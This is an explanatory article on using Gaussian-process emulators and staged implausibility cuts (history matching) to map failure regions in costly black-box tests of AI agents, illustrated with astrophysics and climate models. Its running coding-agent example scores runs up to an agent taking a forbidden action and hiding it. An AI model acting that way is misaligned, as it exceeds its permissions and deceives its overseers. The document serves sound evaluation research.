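# Gaussian-process emulators and staged implausibility cuts for finding failures in black-box AI evaluations

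## The search problem and the concepts it needs

History matching is a method for searching the inputs of a computer simulation that is too slow or expensive to run often. Statisticians developed it in the 1990s for models of oil reservoirs, where engineers wanted to find every model setting that could have produced the pressures recorded at the wells. The method fits a fast statistical model, called an emulator, to the runs made so far. The emulator, usually a Gaussian process (a probability model over functions), predicts the result of a new run with a margin of error. If the prediction for an input is too far from the result sought, the search rules out that input without running the simulation there. The search then runs the simulation on some of the remaining inputs, fits a better emulator, and uses it to rule out more.

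Testing an AI model can pose a similar problem. An evaluator wants to know which inputs make the model behave badly, but each test costs money and nobody can try every input. Could the same staged elimination map the failures with fewer tests than random testing, or than adaptive red-teaming, which bases each new attack on the model's earlier responses? The answer depends largely on how rare the failures are and what the evaluator wants to learn about them.

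### Black boxes and failure regions

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By this definition, a language model with billions of parameters is a black box even to the company that holds its weights. The evaluator can only give it inputs and observe its outputs.

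An evaluator might test a coding agent, a language model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a file system and a browser. The evaluator builds scenarios from three settings: how long the task would take a skilled person (up to 10 hours), how many tools the agent may use, and how sharply the user's request conflicts with the operator's standing instructions. Each combination of settings is a point in the test space. In a test run, the evaluator runs the agent on one scenario and grades the transcript. The grade is the failure score, here from 0 (the agent respected every instruction) to 10 (it took a forbidden action and hid it). The evaluator then picks a threshold λ, say 7, and the failure region is the set of scenarios that score 7 or more. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing generative models, defines the region the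 same way, as $\{x : f(x) \ge \lambda\}$. In the example, this region might be one corner of the test space, with long tasks, many tools and a sharp conflict, or it might be several separate pockets.

Agents are random, so the same scenario can score 2 on one run and 8 on the next. We therefore define $f(x)$ as the average score over repeated runs, and any single run gives $f(x)$ plus noise. The score also depends on the grader. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge that flags borderline outputs raises the measured harm rate even if the model hasn't changed.

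A graded score helps a search because it can show how close a passing run came to failing, which a pass/fail result cannot. For aircraft, Corso and colleagues give the miss distance as a common choice of score. Two planes that pass 600 feet apart have not collided, but a search has reason to test similar scenarios. Pass/fail results are enough for counting failures, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes/no failure indicator, which is sufficient for its purpose.

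### Finding a failure, mapping the region, measuring the rate

To prove that an agent can fail, an evaluator needs only one failed run. Corso and colleagues call this falsification, and the search stops at the first failure. To repair the agent or decide which uses to forbid, an evaluator needs the whole failure region. A regulator may care mostly about how often failures occur in ordinary use, which also requires a probability distribution over the test space that gives common scenarios more weight than rare ones.

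A method that achieves one of these goals may not achieve the others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Suppose the failure region has two pockets, one containing 0.9% of randomly drawn scenarios and the other 0.1%. Random testing finds its first failure after about 100 runs, and nine times out of ten that failure is in the larger pocket. Finding one in the smaller pocket takes about 1,000 runs. Even then, the evaluator has only a few points inside each pocket and little idea where the edges are.

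Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that estimating the failure rate also achieves falsification, since the estimate requires finding failures. That seems right, but a good estimate can still miss a whole failure region. An evaluator who misses the smaller pocket gets a rate of 0.9% instead of 1%, which is close enough for most purposes but useless to anyone whose users' inputs fall in that pocket. Moss and colleagues list characterising all the failure regions as a separate aim, and history matching is a method for that aim.

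### What random testing costs

Random testing draws scenarios independently from the chosen distribution. If a fraction $p$ of runs fail, finding the first failure takes $1/p$ runs on average. At $p$ = 1%, that average is 100 runs, but more than a third of evaluators who make 100 runs will see no failure.

Suppose every run passes. The chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $\ln(20)/p$, or roughly $3/p$. So after about $3/p$ clean runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$. Medicine has used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember that after $n$ operations without a given complication, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$. Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI safety benchmarks and calculates that bounding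 the rate at 1% takes exactly 299 clean prompts. A clean pass through AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, therefore bounds the rate at a little under 0.6%.

| What the evaluator wants | Rule | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first failure, on average | $1/p$ | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
| 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, if all runs pass | $3/p$ | 300 runs | 30,000 runs |
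| 50 failures, for a rough outline of the region | $50/p$ | 5,000 runs | 500,000 runs |
| The rate itself, with a standard error of 10% | $100/p$ | 10,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |

The figure of 50 failures is arbitrary. Mapping has no general formula because the number of runs depends on the shape of the region and how precisely the evaluator needs to know its edges. The last row follows from the relative error of an estimated rate, which is about one over the square root of the number of failures seen, so an error of 10% requires 100 failures. Researchers do work at the scale of a million runs when each run takes little compute. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses an evaluation size of one million to distinguish models that all look perfect on grade-school mathematics. On one problem template, gpt-oss-20b fails 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct fails 0.0614%.

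The $3/p$ rule holds only for independent draws from the distribution whose failure rate is being estimated. If an emulator chooses 300 tests and they all pass, the evaluator has not shown that the failure rate is below 1%, because the tests were not drawn independently from that distribution. Any method that saves runs by choosing its tests gives up this guarantee and needs other support for its conclusions.

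Deciding when to stop is also difficult, because most ordinary confidence limits become invalid if a developer checks the results after every run and stops when they look good enough. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound on the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure not seen before, and this bound stays valid whenever the developer decides to stop. It is about the closest random testing comes to a stopping rule for mapping. But the bound weights each kind of failure by how often users would meet it, so a small pocket of failures can remain undiscovered even when the developer has applied the rule correctly.

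### When a run is worth saving

If each test is a single prompt that costs a cent, 30,000 tests cost \$300. At that price, an evaluator should probably test at random and keep the statistical guarantee that random testing provides.

The cost calculation is different for agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on coding, web, science and customer-service tasks for about \$40,000, or \$1.84 each. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about \$55,000. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive worlds from video, one episode costs about \$14 with Fable 5.1 and about \$6 with GPT-6 Astra. At \$14 each, 30,000 episodes would cost \$420,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives the cost of a single pass over an agent benchmark as several hundred dollars to more than \$2,200, and a development cycle may need dozens of passes.

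The longest evaluation runs can take days and cost thousands of dollars. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for \$251. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a single run of one of the largest tasks cost \$2,600 and kept the agent working for 19 days, whereas many software benchmarks cap spending at about \$1 to \$10 per task. If 1% of runs fail, finding one failure takes a hundred random runs on average, which would cost \$260,000 at \$2,600 each. Long runs are a particular problem for staged methods. An evaluator with enough computers can make a hundred random runs in parallel, but each stage of a history match has to wait for the one before, so three stages of 19-day runs take at least 57 days.

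Repeating runs to average out the noise multiplies these costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that eight repeats would raise the leaderboard's \$40,000 to about \$320,000. The same article reports that testing on well-chosen subsets has cut the cost of question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200, but the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Those subsets preserve the ranking of models, which is much easier to preserve than the location of their failures.

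### Rejection ABC and the turn to emulators

Statisticians who fit simulators to data also need many runs to find rare successes. They want the parameter values under which a simulator could have produced some observed data, but nobody can write down the probability of the data as a formula. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) avoids the need for a formula by running the simulator many times. In its simplest version, rejection ABC, the statistician draws a parameter value from a prior distribution (which describes how likely each value seemed beforehand), runs the simulator with it, and keeps the value if the output lies within a tolerance ε of the data. This is random testing with "close to the data" in place of "score of at least λ". A smaller ε gives a more accurate answer but fewer acceptances. If one run in 10,000 passes, collecting 1,000 accepted values takes ten million runs.

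Wilkinson (2014), in *Accelerating ABC methods using Gaussian processes*, argues that ABC wastes information from its simulator runs. Even its more refined versions sample at random and use past runs only to decide where to step next. But in many simulators a small change in the parameters makes a small change in the result, so a run at one value carries information about nearby values. Emulators use this information, and statisticians were already applying them to slow simulators. Wilkinson brought one into ABC by fitting a Gaussian process to the logarithm of the likelihood (the probability of the data at each parameter value) and using it to rule out parameter values without running the simulator there.

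### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) treats the unknown function $f$ as random. Before any runs, the score at each input has a normal distribution with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the scores at any two inputs are correlated. The formula for their covariance is the kernel. A common choice is the squared exponential:

$$k(x,x') = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

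Here $\ell$ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the correlation between outputs falls as their inputs move apart. Outputs at two inputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At three length-scales the correlation is 0.01, so a run at one input barely helps predict the result at the other. Moss and colleagues prefer $\exp(-|x-x'|/\ell)$, which allows more jagged functions. When the test space has several dimensions, each can have its own length-scale, and Wilkinson estimates these by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable.

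The last ingredient is the noise variance $v^2$, the spread of scores when the evaluator repeats the same input. Given runs at $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with scores $\mathbf{y}$, the GP's mean and variance at an untested input $x$ are

$$m(x) = \mu + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K + v^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mu)$$

$$s^2(x) = \tau^2 - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K + v^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

where $K$ holds the covariances among the tested inputs, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds those between $x$ and each tested input, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean starts at $\mu$ and moves by a weighted sum of the surprises, the amounts by which each score differed from $\mu$. The variance starts at $\tau^2$ and falls as runs accumulate nearby. Note that $\mathbf{y}$ does not appear in the second formula. With the kernel fixed, an evaluator can work out how much a run would reduce the uncertainty before paying for it. (These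 formulas describe the average score $f(x)$; a single new run also has its own noise, so its variance is $s^2(x) + v^2$.) The matrix inversion takes time proportional to $n^3$, which is trivial for a few hundred runs.

Return to the coding agent, and vary only the task length. Three runs, at 1, 4 and 7 hours, score 1, 2 and 6. Let $\mu$ = 3, $\tau$ = 2, $\ell$ = 2 hours and $v$ = 0.5. The matrix $K + v^2 I$ then has 4.25 on its diagonal, 1.30 for runs three hours apart and 0.04 for the pair six hours apart. The formulas give:

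| Task length | $m(x)$ | $s(x)$ | Standard deviations from $m(x)$ up to λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (tested) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 12.2 |
| 2.5 hours | 1.0 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| 5.5 hours | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 7 hours (tested) | 5.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 8.5 hours | 5.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 hours | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

At 7 hours the mean is 5.8, slightly below the observed 6, because the GP treats part of that score as noise. With a deterministic simulator there is no noise term, and the curve passes through every run. mogp-emulator's *Example* plots such a case, with six runs of a sine wave and a band of three standard deviations on either side of the mean. At 10 hours the mean is lower than at 7 because there are no runs nearby, so it moves back towards its starting value of 3. The standard deviation there is 1.9, almost the initial 2. The lower mean is therefore not evidence that very long tasks are safer,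 since none have been tested.

The last column is the simplest form of implausibility, the measure history matching uses to remove inputs, usually those where it exceeds 3. By that standard, the three runs are already enough to remove the 5.5-hour task from the search. But this depends heavily on the length-scale. If $\ell$ is 1 hour instead of 2, the prediction at 5.5 hours becomes 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1.8. The threshold is then only 1.9 standard deviations away, so the task stays in the search. The three scores have almost exactly the same probability under both length-scales, so these runs give the evaluator no reason to prefer the one that removes the task.

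## How an implausibility cut works, wave by wave

The worked example used the distance from each predicted score to the threshold λ, in standard deviations of the emulator. Statisticians who match a simulator to real measurements need a distance that also accounts for uncertainty in the target. For example, the pressure gauge at an oil well has some error, and even the best reservoir model simplifies the rock.

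### The implausibility formula

Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2010), in *Galaxy Formation*, define the implausibility $I(x)$ of an input $x$ by

$$I^2(x) = \frac{(m(x) - z)^2}{s^2(x) + \sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $z$ is the measurement that the simulator should reproduce, $m(x)$ and $s^2(x)$ are the emulator's mean and variance, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the measurement error. $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the model discrepancy, the gap between the simulator and reality that would remain even at the best possible setting.

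The denominator has three variances because each accounts for a different source of error. If a scientist had run the simulator at $x$ and knew the true state of the system, only model discrepancy could explain a gap between the two, so the denominator would be $\sigma_d^2$ alone. In practice the scientist has a measurement instead of the true state, which adds $\sigma_e^2$. At most inputs the scientist also has the emulator's prediction instead of a simulator run, which adds $s^2(x)$.

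Suppose the gauge at a well recorded 200 bar and the emulator predicts 230 bar for some setting, with $s$ = 8, $\sigma_d$ = 5 and $\sigma_e$ = 2. The implausibility is $30/\sqrt{64 + 25 + 4}$, or 3.1, so a cutoff of 3 removes the setting. If $s$ were 12, the implausibility would be 2.3 and the setting would stay. More runs can shrink $s$ but not the other two terms, so even with a perfect emulator, every setting whose predicted pressure is within about 16 bar of the recorded one would stay.

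A low implausibility can therefore mean that the input matches well or that the emulator is still poor there. Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, apply the method to simulations of particle collisions and warn against reading a low value as a good fit. This is why the literature calls inputs in the retained region "non-implausible". The emulator can't yet exclude them, but nobody has shown that they match.

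If the simulator is random, the denominator must also include its noise. Iskauskas and colleagues add it to the model discrepancy. The noise was larger than the measurement error for about 8% of their measurements, and five times larger in the worst cases. Without this term, the cut could have removed good inputs.

### Why the cutoff is usually 3

If the gap between prediction and measurement were normally distributed, an acceptable input would have an implausibility below 3 about 99.7% of the time. Since nobody can be sure that it is, statisticians rely on a rule that Friedrich Pukelsheim set out in 1994. For any continuous distribution with a single peak, even one that is lopsided or has heavy tails, at least 95% of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean. So a cutoff of 3 wrongly removes a given acceptable input at most 5% of the time, and usually much less often.

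The rule assumes that the emulator's standard deviation is right, and no choice of distribution protects against an emulator that is overconfident. If the true errors are normal but have twice the standard deviation the emulator gives, a cutoff of 3 is equivalent to a cutoff of 1.5, and the search discards about 13% of acceptable inputs.

The cutoff need not be 3. According to the MUCM toolkit's *Discussion* of cutoffs, part of an online guide to emulators from a British research project, a searcher who can remove enough of the space with a cutoff of 4 may as well use 4. Simulators with many outputs also need higher cutoffs, because each additional unrelated output gives an acceptable input another chance to fail by bad luck. For searches that remove an input when any one output's implausibility exceeds the cutoff, the guide gives 3.2 or 3.5 as examples for a few highly correlated outputs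 and 4 to 5 for many uncorrelated ones.

### One wave from start to finish

A wave begins with a design, a choice of inputs at which to run the simulator. In the first wave, the design should cover the whole space evenly. A common choice is the Latin hypercube. For a design of 10 runs, the statistician divides the range of each input into 10 equal intervals and places the runs so that every interval of every input contains exactly one. This prevents the design from leaving half of some input's range untested, as a random sample might. Wilkinson prefers Sobol sequences, which also fill the space evenly and have the advantage that one can add points later.

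The next step is to run the simulator at these inputs and fit the emulator. Vernon and colleagues model the broad trend with a polynomial, rather than the constant mean used in the earlier example, and model local departures from that trend with a Gaussian process. They build a separate emulator for each output, using only the inputs that affect that output most, and add a small noise term for the effect of the other inputs.

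Before cutting anything, the statistician checks the emulator on runs that were not used to fit it. Iskauskas and colleagues ran their simulator at 800 inputs in each wave, fitted the emulators to 300 or 350 of them and kept the rest for checking. They compared predictions with results, looked for a consistent bias, and checked that the emulator did not reject any input whose actual output was acceptable. A handful of emulators needed repair in each wave, and the team usually fixed them by slightly increasing the variance or adding one or two runs to the fit.

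The statistician then computes the implausibility of each input of interest and removes any input that exceeds the cutoff. This takes almost no time; Iskauskas and colleagues put a typical emulator prediction at around a ten-millionth of a second.

The last step is to choose a new set of inputs inside the retained region. There is no formula for the region's shape, only a test of whether an input lies inside it, so Vernon and colleagues spread 9,500 candidate points over the original space and tested each one. The 1,414 that passed became the runs of the second wave. The proportion that passed, 14.9%, also estimates the fraction of the original space that was retained.

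This trial-and-error approach is slow when the region is tiny. Williamson and Vernon (2018), in *Efficient uniform designs for multi-wave computer experiments*, needed points in a region that filled about 0.001% of the space, so finding 1,000 points would take about 100 million candidates. They developed a sampler that moves towards the region through successively stricter cutoffs. They also point out that the Latin hypercube points that survive a cut may not cover the retained region evenly.

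The cycle then repeats. It makes sense to stop when $s^2(x)$ is much smaller than $\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2$ throughout the retained region, because a better emulator would then remove little more, but the money often runs out first. The search can also end with an empty region. In that case no setting of the simulator reproduces the measurements within the stated errors, so either the simulator or those errors are wrong. Rejection ABC can hide this problem if the statistician sets the tolerance ε to accept a certain number of inputs, because it then returns the closest-fitting inputs however poorly they fit.

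### Why later emulators are better

The first emulator only has to identify inputs that are clearly wrong. Making it accurate over the whole space would usually take far too many runs, and most of that accuracy would be wasted. If a setting gives a pressure of 400 bar when the gauge recorded 200, it makes no difference whether the emulator predicts 380 or 420.

Emulation gets easier in later waves, most obviously because the runs lie closer together. Vernon and colleagues made 993 runs over the full space in their first wave and 1,414 runs over 14.9% of it in their second, so the density rose almost tenfold. By the fourth wave, with 2,011 runs in 1.6% of the space, it was about 127 times the original density.

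The function also becomes simpler. Over a small enough region, almost any smooth curve looks like a straight line or a parabola, which a polynomial can fit well. The range of outputs shrinks too. Wilkinson's log-likelihoods for a model of animal populations ran from about −5 down to −1,000, and few emulators can follow such a range accurately. After the first cuts have removed the worst values, the emulator has much less variation to explain.

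Cutting also reveals weaker effects. If two inputs dominate an output, they mask the influence of the others. Once the search has confined those two to a narrow range, the others account for more of the remaining variation and the emulator can include them. Similarly, an output that was too irregular to emulate in the first wave may become smooth enough to emulate by the third, and may then remove a good part of the space.

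### The Galform study

Vernon, Goldstein and Bower developed their version of the method on Galform, a simulator from Durham University that follows about a million galaxies from the beginning of the universe to the present. Galform has 17 uncertain inputs, such as the energy that exploding stars give to the surrounding gas. The team wanted to find every setting that reproduced the number of galaxies observed at each level of brightness, in blue and in infrared light, but did not know whether any existed. One run took about 20 hours, according to their shorter 2014 paper, also titled *Galaxy Formation*. The team had access to 256 processors.

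None of the 993 runs in the first wave was acceptable. They were still enough to rule out 85% of the space.

| Wave | Runs | Outputs emulated | Cutoff on highest implausibility | On second highest | On third highest | Share of space left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993 | 7 | none | 2.7 | 2.3 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 1,414 | 11 | none | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1,620 | 11 | none | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.6% |
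| 4 | 2,011 | 11 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.26% |
| Final runs | 2,000 | none | 2.5 | none | none | 0.039% |

From the third wave on, the team also applied a cutoff to a combined measure that allows for correlations between the outputs.

For the last row, the team ran Galform itself at 2,000 points in the region left by wave 4 instead of fitting a fifth emulator. They judged the actual outputs, with no emulator variance in the denominator and a stricter cutoff of 2.5. Of these runs, 306 (about 15%) passed, and 15% of 0.26% gives the final 0.039%.

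At that rate, random runs would find an acceptable setting about once in 2,600 tries, so it is unsurprising that all 993 first-wave runs failed. Collecting 306 acceptable runs at random would have taken roughly 785,000 runs. The four waves and the final batch took 8,038, not counting diagnostic and preliminary runs. Those 8,038 runs still needed about 18 years of processor time, or just under a month if all 256 processors had worked on nothing else. Vernon and colleagues suspect that fewer runs might have given broadly similar results.

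Much of the work was judging the errors. A fault in the code prevented the team from varying all 17 inputs at once until the fourth wave, so they fixed nine of the less important ones for the first three. They made 1,000 extra runs to measure how much those nine mattered and added the resulting variance to the model discrepancy. The rest of the discrepancy came mainly from the judgement of Bower, the team's cosmologist, who was wary of naming a single value and gave a range instead. The team removed a combination of input values only if it failed for every value in that range. Early runs also suggested that acceptable matches lay only at the very lowest values of one input, where the outputs changed rapidly, so the team used its reciprocal to spread out that end of the range.

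The cosmologists were surprised that the retained region was a tiny part of the space by volume, yet stretched across much of the range of several inputs, because a change in one input could compensate for a change in another. An optimiser that stopped at the single best setting would have missed this. At each wave the team also checked whether the region had split into separate pieces, each of which would have needed its own emulator, but it never did. A failure region made of several pockets would be harder to handle than Galform's single region.

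### Why early waves ignore the highest implausibility

A simulator with seven emulated outputs gives seven implausibilities for each input. One rule is to remove the input if the highest of them exceeds the cutoff, since an acceptable input must match all seven measurements. Under this rule, a single emulator that is wrong in some part of the space can remove good inputs there, even when the other six predict a match.

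Early emulators are often poor. In the first Galform wave, the polynomial part explained 92% of the variation in the best-predicted output but only 59% in the worst. Vernon and colleagues therefore didn't use each input's highest implausibility at first. They removed an input only if its implausibility exceeded 2.7 for at least two outputs or 2.3 for at least three, so no single emulator could rule out an input. They added a cutoff of 3.2 on the highest implausibility in wave 4, when the emulators had become more accurate.

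The team set both early cutoffs below 3, lower than Pukelsheim's rule would suggest, because 200 diagnostic runs made 3 seem more cautious than necessary. The runs that the lower cutoffs would have discarded had actual outputs that matched very poorly.

This protection requires several outputs. A search for AI failures that uses a single failure score lacks it, so the search needs a higher cutoff or a larger variance to be cautious.

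### Wilkinson's one-sided rule

The formula of Vernon and colleagues penalises a prediction for being too high as much as for being too low. That makes sense for a pressure or a count of galaxies. It makes no sense for a likelihood, where higher is always better. Wilkinson, who emulates the log-likelihood, removes an input $x$ only if

$$m(x) + 3s(x) < \max_i \hat{l}(x_i) - T$$

The left side is an optimistic estimate of the log-likelihood at $x$, three standard deviations above the mean. The right side is the best log-likelihood among the runs so far, minus a margin $T$. Wilkinson mostly uses $T$ = 10. If an input's log-likelihood is 10 below the best, the data are about 22,000 times less likely under that input than under the best one, so removing it hardly changes the answer.

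Suppose the best run has a log-likelihood of −5, which puts the threshold at −15. An input with a predicted mean of −60 and a standard deviation of 12 has an optimistic estimate of −24, so the search removes it. If the standard deviation were 20, the estimate would be 0 and the input would stay. Wilkinson keeps $T$ fixed from wave to wave, and later waves remove more inputs because the uncertainty falls. In the population model, the first wave removed 45% of the space, and the first four together removed more than 97%.

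A search for failures needs the same one-sided form, with λ on the right:

$$m(x) + 3s(x) < \lambda$$

Under the two-sided formula with a target of 7, a scenario with a predicted score of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would have an implausibility of 5. The search would discard one of the worst failures in the space because its predicted score is too far above the target. The one-sided rule keeps the scenario.

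A fixed λ is also a little safer than Wilkinson's moving threshold. When the estimate from each run is noisy, the highest estimate tends to be one that noise has pushed up. The threshold is then too high, and the rule cuts more than intended.

### Why the search keeps every emulator

The first emulator is still needed after the second, more accurate one is built, because the second was trained only on runs inside the retained region and its predictions elsewhere are extrapolations.

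In the coding-agent example, the prediction for a 10-hour task drifted back towards the starting mean because there were no runs nearby. Suppose a second wave contains only scenarios with scores of 4 or more, and the new emulator's starting mean is 6. Far from its runs, in a part of the space where the first wave found scores of 1 and 2, it would predict a score near 6 with a wide margin. Used alone, it would bring back inputs that the search had removed for good reason. An emulator with a polynomial trend can do worse, since a polynomial may rise or fall steeply outside the range of its data.

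The retained region after several waves is therefore the set of inputs that pass every test so far. In the notation of Williamson and Vernon, with $I_k$ for the implausibility in wave $k$ and $a_k$ for its cutoff, the region after wave $j$ is

$$\{x : I_k(x) \le a_k \text{ for all } k = 1, \dots, j\}$$

To judge a new input, the search applies the first emulator, then the second if the input passes, and so on. Wilkinson found that three or four waves were enough for most problems. With more waves, the growing chain of emulators becomes cumbersome.

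### Cuts that the search cannot undo

The same arrangement produces the method's main weakness. Holden, Edwards and colleagues (2015), in *ABC for climate*, observe that when each new emulator covers only the retained region, a mistaken cut "can never be rectified". The search makes no more runs in the removed region, so it can't find evidence of the mistake. Later emulators may still pass every check, because all the checking runs come from the retained region.

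In the coding-agent example, the cut removed the 5.5-hour task only because the emulator's length-scale was 2 hours rather than 1. If there were a narrow pocket of failures around 5.5 hours, the cut would have permanently excluded it. Holden and colleagues give a real example from a small climate model with two inputs. They fitted an emulator to 10 runs chosen in advance, none of which fell near one corner of the input space, and the emulator's map of the acceptable region was wrong in that corner.

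The risk also accumulates across waves. If each wave wrongly removes up to 5% of acceptable inputs, four waves can remove up to 20%. With normal errors and accurate variances, the total loss would be nearer 1%, but the variances are least reliable around rare, narrow failures.

The simplest precaution is to cut less in the early waves. Raising the cutoff or ignoring the highest implausibility does this. Holden and colleagues suggest matching fewer measurements at first, or allowing a wider tolerance around them, and then gradually tightening the standard. In a search for failures scoring 7 or more, the first wave might remove only scenarios that seem unable to reach 4, and the second those that seem unable to reach 5.5. Cutting less leaves a larger region to explore in the next wave.

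Diagnostic runs can easily fail to reveal a bad cut. If 0.039% of the space is acceptable, as in Galform, 200 runs spread over the whole space will contain on average 0.08 acceptable ones. A check that no acceptable run lies in the removed part would therefore almost always pass, even if the cut had removed every acceptable input. Vernon and colleagues were reassured because the discarded runs were nowhere near acceptable. That is better evidence, but it depends on the output changing smoothly enough for near misses to show up around every acceptable input.

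According to the MUCM toolkit's *Discussion* of repeated waves, a new emulator may justify restoring an input cut in an earlier wave if the input lies just outside the retained region and only just exceeded the cutoff. The new emulator is not valid farther from that region.

A more thorough remedy is to keep one emulator for the whole space and refit it to all the runs. No cut is then final, because a new run can raise the prediction or the uncertainty anywhere. Holden and colleagues recommend adding runs to such an emulator one at a time, where it is least certain whether an input is acceptable. For a failure region, the emulator's probability that an input belongs to it is

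$$p(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{m(x) - \lambda}{s(x)}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Inputs with $p(x)$ near 0 or 1 are settled, and those near 0.5 are not. Doubtful inputs tend to lie along the edge of the region or in places with no runs. Holden and colleagues choose the next run to reduce the average uncertainty over the whole space as much as possible, and in their small climate model ten runs chosen this way mapped the region better than thirty chosen in advance.

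A global emulator also has drawbacks. It usually has to use the same length-scales everywhere, although the output may be flat in one part of the space and jagged in another. It also loses the accuracy that later waves gain by fitting a simpler function. If the search adds runs one at a time, they can't run in parallel, which hardly matters for a simulator that finishes in seconds but is a problem for an agent that works for days. A compromise for such an agent is to choose runs in small batches and reserve a few in each batch for the parts of the space that the search has already removed.

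## How many runs the method has saved on costly simulators

Nobody made the 785,000 random runs that Galform would have needed, so that number is only a calculation. Measuring a saving requires running a second method on the same simulator, and the result depends heavily on how good that method is. Published savings range from a factor of about 2 to about 140, and the smaller ones tend to come from comparisons with stronger methods.

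### Wilkinson's population and fossil models

Wilkinson made two such comparisons. The first used the Ricker model, which simulates an animal population whose size swings almost chaotically. Its three unknown parameters are the growth rate, the size of the random shocks, and a factor that converts the population into the number of animals counted. Wilkinson wanted to find the posterior distribution, which describes how probable each parameter value is given the data.

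Simon Wood's competing method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. At every step it runs the simulator 500 times to estimate the likelihood. Wilkinson ran it for 100,000 steps, which took 50 million simulator runs. The GP method also made 500 runs at each input, but it needed only about 700 inputs, or 350,000 runs, for the four waves that removed more than 97% of the space.

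The factor of 140 could be too low or too high. Wilkinson thinks 100,000 steps were probably too few, and a longer walk would have needed more simulator runs. But MCMC methods of this kind usually estimate the likelihood afresh at every step, even when a parameter value repeats. Part of the saving therefore comes from reusing old runs, which an emulator can do without implausibility cuts. The two methods also gave slightly different estimates of the size of the random shocks. Wilkinson has usually found the GP method least accurate for parameters that describe a spread.

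The second model estimates how much older the first primate is than the oldest known primate fossil. It has five parameters, and the data are counts of known primate species from 14 geological epochs. Rejection ABC took 13.6 million runs to accept 2,000 parameter values. The GP method ran the simulator 10,000 times at each of 128 inputs, spread over two waves, for a total of 1.28 million runs. That is about a tenth as many, but rejection ABC is the simplest form of ABC.

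This example also shows why pass/fail results are hard to emulate. Each run either landed within the tolerance or did not, so Wilkinson had to estimate the acceptance rate at each input from repeated runs. In about half of the input space, none of the 10,000 runs at each input passed. Wilkinson left those inputs out of the fit because a GP cannot be fitted to the logarithm of zero. An evaluator who records only whether an agent failed would have the same difficulty wherever failures are rare.

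Wilkinson then removed the tolerance and used the GP to approximate the exact posterior. This took about 30 million runs over four waves, with 100,000 runs at each of 301 inputs. That is more than twice as many runs as rejection ABC had used, but Wilkinson knows of no other method that can produce this posterior, so the saving can't be calculated.

Emulators can also save much less. *A comparison of emulation methods for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Jabot, Lagarrigues and colleagues, 2014) found that an emulator gave the same accuracy with about half as many simulations when the budget was between 500 and 2,000. With larger budgets the gain was negligible. Local regressions, which fit a simple curve to the runs nearest each input, did as well as Gaussian processes or better.

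### The GENIE-1 climate study

GENIE-1 is a simplified model of the Earth's climate and carbon cycle. Holden and colleagues varied 24 of its parameters to find many settings that gave a plausible pre-industrial climate. They judged each run on eight outputs, including the average air temperature, the extent of Antarctic sea ice and the carbon stored in vegetation. Each run simulated 25,000 years and took about 10 days on one processor.

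They began with 500 runs spread evenly over the space in a Latin hypercube. These runs used more than ten years of processor time, and only four were plausible. The team then fitted an emulator to each output, drew new settings at random, and ran the simulator only where all eight emulators predicted a plausible value. As runs finished, they rebuilt the emulators with the new data. The share of completed guided runs that were plausible rose from 24% to 65%. Of 1,000 guided runs, 885 finished and 471 were plausible.

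These emulators were ordinary regressions with linear and quadratic terms, not Gaussian processes (GPs), so the study is evidence for guiding a search with a statistical model that is quick to run, but not for GPs in particular. Holden and colleagues expect that GPs would have done better, partly because researchers could use a GP's margin of error to choose settings with a high probability of success.

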